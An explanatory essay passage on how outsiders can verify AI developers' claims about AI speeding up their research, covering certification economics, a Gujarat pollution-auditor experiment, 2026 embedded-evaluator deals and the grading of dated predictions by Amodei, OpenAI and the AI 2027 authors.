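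Few accountants could do this work without help from someone who understands AI research. ISAE 3000 allows them to use an expert, but they have to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, and ask an outside expert about interests that might bias the work. The IAASB (2026) has amended this standard and the one on agreed-upon procedures to deal with outside experts, effective from December 2026. Finding an expert without such interests could be hard, because many people who know enough about training advanced models have worked for a developer or might want to.

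### Why a certifier might reveal very little

Even a competent and honest certifier may have reasons not to publish exact figures. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied firms that learn what sellers know and then choose how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

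Suppose four developers have speedups of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. They all want to look fast, and each extra point in outsiders' estimate of its speedup is worth $1 million to a developer. Only one firm certifies speedups, and it charges everyone the same fee. If it certifies exact figures, it can earn at most $1.5 million, for example by charging $500,000 to each of the three developers above 1. A higher fee would lose the developer at 1.5, which gains only half a point, worth $500,000, by not being mistaken for a 1.

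Now suppose the firm certifies only that a speedup is at least 1.5. Outsiders estimate the speedup of each of the three certified developers at 2.17, the average for the three, and that of the uncertified one at 1. The firm can charge each of the three almost $1.17 million, for a total of almost $3.5 million, which is more than twice what it earns when it reveals more.

The developer at 3 is hardly better off than if it had bought nothing and let outsiders think it was at 1. If a rival certifier offered to certify exact figures for $500,000, the developer at 3 would gain about $1.5 million by switching, and the developer at 2 about $500,000. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

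METR isn't trying to maximise its fees, so this problem doesn't directly apply to it. A problem more relevant to AI arises when the seller chooses the test. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail certificates are then likely to dominate the market. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of household appliances in the United States, where the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact amount. A developer that wanted to look slow might similarly pay for a certificate that its speedup was below 2, which it would get whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97.

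Competition among evaluators might also work less well for speedups than in Lizzeri's model, where the seller already knows what the certifier discovers. A developer may not know its own speedup, so evaluators have to estimate it themselves, and honest evaluators may reach quite different answers. The developer could then hire the one whose methods gave the answer it liked.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

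*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies can't choose or pay their own auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules already barred an auditor from working at one plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors caught filing false reports could lose their licences.

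These safeguards weren't enough. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. This suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

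- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again, covering a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

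To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where the regulator was less likely to notice them. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants reduced theirs the most.

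Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules. So the change didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business if plants could choose their auditors.

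Some of this could work for AI developers. A second team could recheck a random sample of code labels or recalculate an index. But it couldn't check the speedup itself the way engineers in Gujarat could check emissions, by measuring nearly the same thing a few days later, because nobody can measure the same year of research without AI. If a second team also attributed 80% of Anthropic's speedup to AI, as METR did, their agreement wouldn't show that the figure was right. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky here, since in practice it would mean paying them to agree with one another.

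### The arrangements of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

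Later that month Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
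| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Highest, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The missing architecture details could matter for a speedup estimate, because some progress may come from better architectures, and METR would find it harder to tell how much AI contributed to them.

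OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't, and none of them measures research speed.

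Compared with the reformed system in Gujarat, these arrangements leave developers with much more control. The developers choose their evaluators and decide how much access to give them. Anthropic will also pay Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter, however, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

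METR takes no payment for its evaluations and, according to its *Updates*, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on companies for access. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. METR did criticise Anthropic's risk report in November, so this dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. It could still affect what evaluators ask for or how strongly they word a finding.

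Most proposals for outside checks don't address research productivity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers audits of safety and security practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses how outsiders could assess dangerous capabilities and the measures against them. The AEF-1 standard, to which METR staff contributed, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. A speedup evaluator could follow that standard but would still need criteria for judging the speedup figure.

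Anthropic comes closest to outside review of research speed, through METR's assessment and its plan for embedded evaluators to monitor figures like its R&D Automation Index. In June, Amodei also called for compulsory outside testing in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated R&D that could accelerate the other three risks. A test of automated R&D still wouldn't measure how much faster a company's research has become.

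State laws could strengthen outside audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 for a registry of AI auditors. But an audit requirement helps with speedup claims only if the auditor has to test the speedup. The requirement might cover it indirectly. If an auditor had to check whether a developer was following its own safety policy, and that policy had a threshold for research acceleration, she would need to examine the developer's estimate. A registry would help readers identify the auditor and perhaps learn of complaints about her, but it wouldn't help them judge her criteria.

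### Who should see the evidence?

A developer could publish all the evidence behind its speedup figure, show all of it to a regulator in confidence, or let an evaluator publish conclusions while keeping the evidence private.

Full publication offers the best chance of catching honest mistakes, since anyone can look for them. It would work well for the definition of a code share or the method behind an index. But rivals would learn the most from it, and a developer that had to publish everything would probably collect less evidence or show evaluators less of it.

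A regulator could see the sensitive records and compare several developers using the same method. Voters and investors would still have to trust the regulator, and they might learn very little. The regulator also has to use what it receives. In Gujarat, officials thought the old audits were so inaccurate that they mostly reviewed them as a formality. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But those inspectors work for the regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

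Accountants often publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. ISAE 3000 requires that readers can see the criteria, but not the evidence. Readers of company accounts can accept this partly because somebody else supervises the auditors. In the United States, the PCAOB decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor yet, so readers have to rely much more on the evaluator's reputation.

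Evaluators can at least say how much the missing evidence matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins by stating that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously restrict any study of how much of a speedup is due to AI, because interviews are one of the few sources of evidence about what research would have been like without AI.

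Developers want secrecy partly because they worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' sources. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator who has learned why one company's training runs work well can't forget it when she visits another. Possible precautions include having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Developers may also be more willing to answer difficult questions if they know the answers won't be made public.

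But the precautions have drawbacks. Employees may be less candid about AI's contribution if a colleague is watching, which may be why METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. If each evaluator can work at only one company at a time, one team will also have more difficulty comparing developers by the same standard.

A more basic objection is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence, and the developer usually decides which matters more. A list of the advances behind a new model, with the people and AI systems that contributed to each, would greatly help someone estimate AI's share of the speedup, but it would also help a competitor. An evaluator who can publicly object to a redaction puts some pressure on the company, but readers can't judge the dispute without seeing the redacted text.

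A regulator could settle such disputes by reading both versions and deciding what to publish. Developers might resist this, but an honest developer would benefit, because readers would have less reason to suspect it of removing evidence against its own figure.

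## Do dated predictions discipline what AI leaders say?

If a prediction is about something outsiders can observe, they can check whether it came true without the developer's records. This gives a developer that expects to make more claims a reason to be careful, because people may believe it less after a prediction that was badly wrong. The cheap-talk models described earlier omit this reason because the developer speaks only once in them.

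### What a reputation is worth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who doesn't know an adviser's motives. The adviser can't prove she is reliable, but she can earn trust by repeatedly giving him accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser with bad motives may therefore be truthful for a while, then lie once a lie is worth more to her than the trust it would destroy, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

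Suppose a developer could gain $30 million by exaggerating today. Being believed is worth $10 million to it in every later year, and it loses all of that once outsiders catch it. If it values money a year from now at 80% of money today, the value of its reputation in millions of dollars is

$$10\,(0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + \dots) = 10 \times \frac{0.8}{1-0.8} = 40$$

So the developer tells the truth. But just before a share sale, the same exaggeration might bring in $50 million, and the developer would then make it.

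*Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) applied similar reasoning to a manager whose statements an investor can't verify. The manager communicates nothing if they deal with each other only once, but in repeated dealings she almost always tells the truth, provided she is patient enough, later accounting reports are useful enough for checking her statements, and the investor judges her over a long enough period. The period has to be long because even honest forecasters are sometimes wrong. In the example above, a less patient developer that valued a dollar next year at 70 cents today would value its reputation at only $23 million, so it would lie. It would also lie if outsiders had only an even chance of catching it, because its expected loss from lying would be $20 million.

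Both arguments hold only if others can observe the outcome and the speaker cares whether people believe her later. A developer that will need investors and customers for years probably cares. But no later report will reveal how much its research sped up, so AI leaders' checkable predictions tend to be about proxies, such as the share of code written by AI.

Even when both conditions hold, a speaker may distort her forecasts in order to seem well informed. Suppose everybody thinks a developer has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone this year, and an expert has private evidence about it. Half of all experts have evidence that is always right, and the other half have evidence no better than a coin flip. She doesn't know which kind she is, so she thinks her evidence is right 75% of the time. If it points to failure, she should lower the chance of success to

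$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75} \approx 0.57$$

Success is still more likely than failure, so an expert who mainly wants to be proved right will predict success and keep her evidence to herself. Listeners who realise this learn nothing from her prediction, because she would have made it whatever her evidence showed.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, found that experts with this motive typically don't want to report truthfully and can credibly communicate only part of what they know. In the model in their earlier paper, *Professional Advice* (1999), such an expert can convey at most the direction of her information, not its strength. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) tested the idea in a laboratory and found pervasive misreporting.

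An expert who wants attention may instead predict the opposite of what others do. Suppose nine others have predicted success and everyone who turns out right shares the credit equally. Joining them gives her a 57% chance of a tenth of the credit, while predicting failure gives her a 43% chance of all of it. Some startling predictions about AI may come from experts competing for credit in this way.

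### Managers who forecast their own profits

Company profit forecasts are a good test of reputation, because an audited figure usually follows within a year. Rogers and Stocken studied 955 forecasts by 600 companies between 1996 and 2000 in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002), a working paper whose final version came out in 2005. On average, managers made the forecasts 191 days before the end of the financial year.

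Managers biased their forecasts when the bias was hard to detect. Where profits were difficult to predict, financially distressed companies were more optimistic than healthy ones, and companies in industries dominated by a few firms were more pessimistic than others. The statistical evidence for the first finding was very strong, with a t-statistic of 8.98 (about 2 is the usual minimum). Rogers and Stocken had expected the second, because companies in these industries have more to lose if good news attracts new competitors. An AI developer could likewise be optimistic because it is in financial trouble, or pessimistic because it wants to keep competitors away.

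Investors discounted good news immediately, by about as much as the predictable bias warranted. But they took bad news at face value, though it was no less biased, and corrected their mistake only later. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Stocken advises being sceptical of both.

A good record seems to make forecasts more persuasive. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* follows individual managers and finds that share prices react more strongly to a forecast if the manager's earlier forecasts were more accurate.

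Consistency may matter as well as accuracy. HKUST (2016) describes research by Gilles Hilary, Charles Hsu and Rencheng Wang on whether investors might prefer the less accurate of two forecasters. Suppose one manager always forecasts 2 points too high. Another is right half the time and otherwise 3 points too high or too low, unpredictably. The second has the smaller average error, 1.5 points, but the first is more useful because investors can subtract 2. Likewise, if an AI leader's predictions always took twice as long to come true as he said, they would be easy to correct.

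But 62% of the companies in Rogers and Stocken's sample had a forecast in only one of the five years, so they hardly built a record. American law also protects forecasts that managers make in good faith, and opponents of the 1995 act that extended this protection called it a "license to lie". Rogers and Stocken concluded that market forces were not enough to stop self-serving forecasts, even though the forecasts could be checked against audited profits.

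### Amodei's 90%

Dario Amodei made the best-known dated prediction about AI and code on 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Answering a question about jobs, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

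The deadline for the first part was therefore 10 September 2025. Amodei hedged the second part with "may", and Redwood Research points out that people often leave out that word when they repeat the prediction. He also said programmers would still have to decide what the code should do.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "90% of all the code produced", and by that reading he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that the prediction hadn't come true, but admitted that nobody could easily measure it. Google had said in November 2024 that AI wrote over 25% of its code, and Microsoft had given a figure of about 30% the following April. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave Amodei an F, but a chatbot's guess is poor evidence about the world's code.

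Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

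| Whose code | Had AI reached 90% by the deadline? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | No | The shares at Google and Microsoft |
| All code merged at Anthropic | Probably not | Redwood's estimate of about 50% in October |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Possibly | Redwood's guess that the share was closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Code at some teams in Anthropic | Probably | Redwood's understanding that a minority of teams had reached about 90% |

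To score the prediction fairly, Redwood assumed that Amodei had meant Anthropic and that "three to six months" implied a 65% chance of success within six months, leaving a 35% chance of failure. Redwood's author had expected failure, and estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. This means he would have given failure, the actual outcome, a probability of just over 70%, slightly more than twice Amodei's. This modest win depends on a probability that Amodei never stated.

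In early 2026 Amodei returned to his prediction in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said it had been about "lines of code" and had come true, "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He said he had made it eight or nine months earlier, but it was more than ten months old. He also called the measure "a very weak criterion". Like other shares of code, it wouldn't have been much evidence of research acceleration even if the prediction had come true on time.

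The prediction looked better as time passed. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code hadn't written any code himself for over two months. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes putting the prediction's one-year anniversary in a calendar in expectation of a laugh, but concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in putting it too simply. Anthropic put the AI-written share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. Redwood, a critic of the prediction, had guessed in October that a reasonable version would take 9 to 15 months in total to come true, so it may have been slightly too optimistic as well.

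Amodei lost some credibility with Redwood, which advised against putting much trust in his off-the-cuff statements but said it would still believe precise figures in Anthropic's system cards. Redwood also worried that criticism like its own would lead executives to avoid specific predictions, so it praised him for making one. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, describes the same trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are valuable even when unlikely.

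### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had internal goals of an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Only the dates were specific, though The Information called the prediction very specific. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman said the company's aim for 2028 was to have such a researcher "and define what that means".

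OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave slightly more detail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, he said the intern would significantly accelerate human research and the researcher would run independent projects.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition doesn't mention the number of chips or require research to get faster. OpenAI separately said its findings were consistent with many employees' impression that AI tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

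OpenAI reported in the same post that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. This does not necessarily disqualify the system as an intern, because human interns also need help and "under human direction" sets no limit on how much. OpenAI noted that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so tasks of a few days probably needed more help than the four-to-eight-hour ones. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

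OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. It deserves credit for naming a date eleven months ahead, reporting back on time and publishing a figure that critics could use. But we can't tell what result would have led the company to announce a failure, so its success adds little to its credibility.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions from the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), but mostly against facts that other people could look up. It concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace.

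Some of the individual results were:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, by mid-2025, from a starting point of 72% | 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |

The authors acknowledged that the overall grade depended on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figures. They also admitted to an error in their published graph of the length of coding tasks AI could handle. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published trajectory, but 1.04 times as fast as the one their model actually implied.

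The forecasters had the most trouble grading their prediction of AI's uplift to research. METR's 2025 trial had persuaded them that their estimate for early 2025 was too high, and their new estimate for late 2025 was about where they had thought uplift already stood at the start of the year. One of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the prediction scored only 17% mostly because they had changed their minds about the level of uplift, not how fast it was growing. Although they had worked hard to make checkable predictions, they had to grade this one against their own revised guess.

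These researchers published their misses and used them to adjust their forecasts, as one would hope. But their influence depends on forecasting well, while a developer also has products and shares to sell.

### What a gradable prediction needs

A prediction is much easier to grade if the speaker settles five things in advance:

- Quantity: what someone will count, and what number would be enough.
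- Scope: whose work it covers, and which parts.
- Date: the day on which the count ends.
- Judge: who decides, preferably somebody with no stake in the answer.
- Data: what records the judge will use, and whether others will see them.

Amodei's prediction had a date and a quantity, though the quantity was ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg specified the scope more clearly in April 2025. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him predicting that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project, but he didn't say how to measure half of development.

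OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is still open, so the company could make it gradable now. The right-hand column is an invented example of how:

| | The goal as OpenAI has stated it | A version that outsiders could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A "true automated AI researcher" | The system takes at least 50 of 100 projects from a written question to a sound result, with no human intervention |
| Scope | Not stated | A random draw from all the projects that OpenAI's researchers propose in January 2028 and expect to take a person at least a month |
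| Date | March 2028 | 31 March 2028 |
| Judge | OpenAI, as things stand | Three outside researchers, whom OpenAI names in 2026 and can't replace |
| Data | Not stated | The full list of projects and the agents' logs, which the judges can read, and a count that they publish whatever it is |

The random draw stops OpenAI from choosing projects that suit its system, and the ban on intervention settles whether intervention is allowed, which the intern's definition left open. OpenAI should also state a probability, because "we may totally fail" could mean a 5% chance of failure or a 95% chance. If it gave itself a 30% chance of success, a failure would hardly count against its forecast.

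Even this version would test what the system can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research is going.

### Why a few distant dates aren't enough

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong on 40% of the predictions they made at 60%.

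Suppose a careful developer's predictions come true 80% of the time and a careless one's 50% of the time, and outsiders initially think a developer is equally likely to be either. One success raises the chance that the developer is careful to only 62%. Five successes in a row raise it to 91%, but four successes and a failure leave it at 72%. A developer that made one prediction each quarter could collect five results in fifteen months. OpenAI's two goals are eighteen months apart, so at that spacing the fifth result would come six years after the first.

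A distant date also weakens the penalty for exaggerating. The developer that could gain $30 million by exaggerating was honest because it would lose a reputation worth $40 million, starting the next year. If outsiders couldn't check its claim until the third year, it would keep their trust for the first two. The loss would then be worth only about $26 million today, less than it would gain, so it would exaggerate. By March 2028, some of the people who made OpenAI's prediction may also have left, and investors may have bought and sold its shares several times.

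A developer also has more excuses for missing a distant date. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons, and another such pause might make it miss its 2028 goal even if AI had made its research much faster. An outsider would struggle to tell whether such an excuse was valid.

Redwood would like Anthropic to make predictions 3 to 12 months ahead, including about how much AI speeds up its engineers, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. Such predictions would build a record faster, but only on the subjects they cover. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A developer could likewise predict its benchmark scores perfectly every quarter and still be wrong about how much AI speeds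 up its research.
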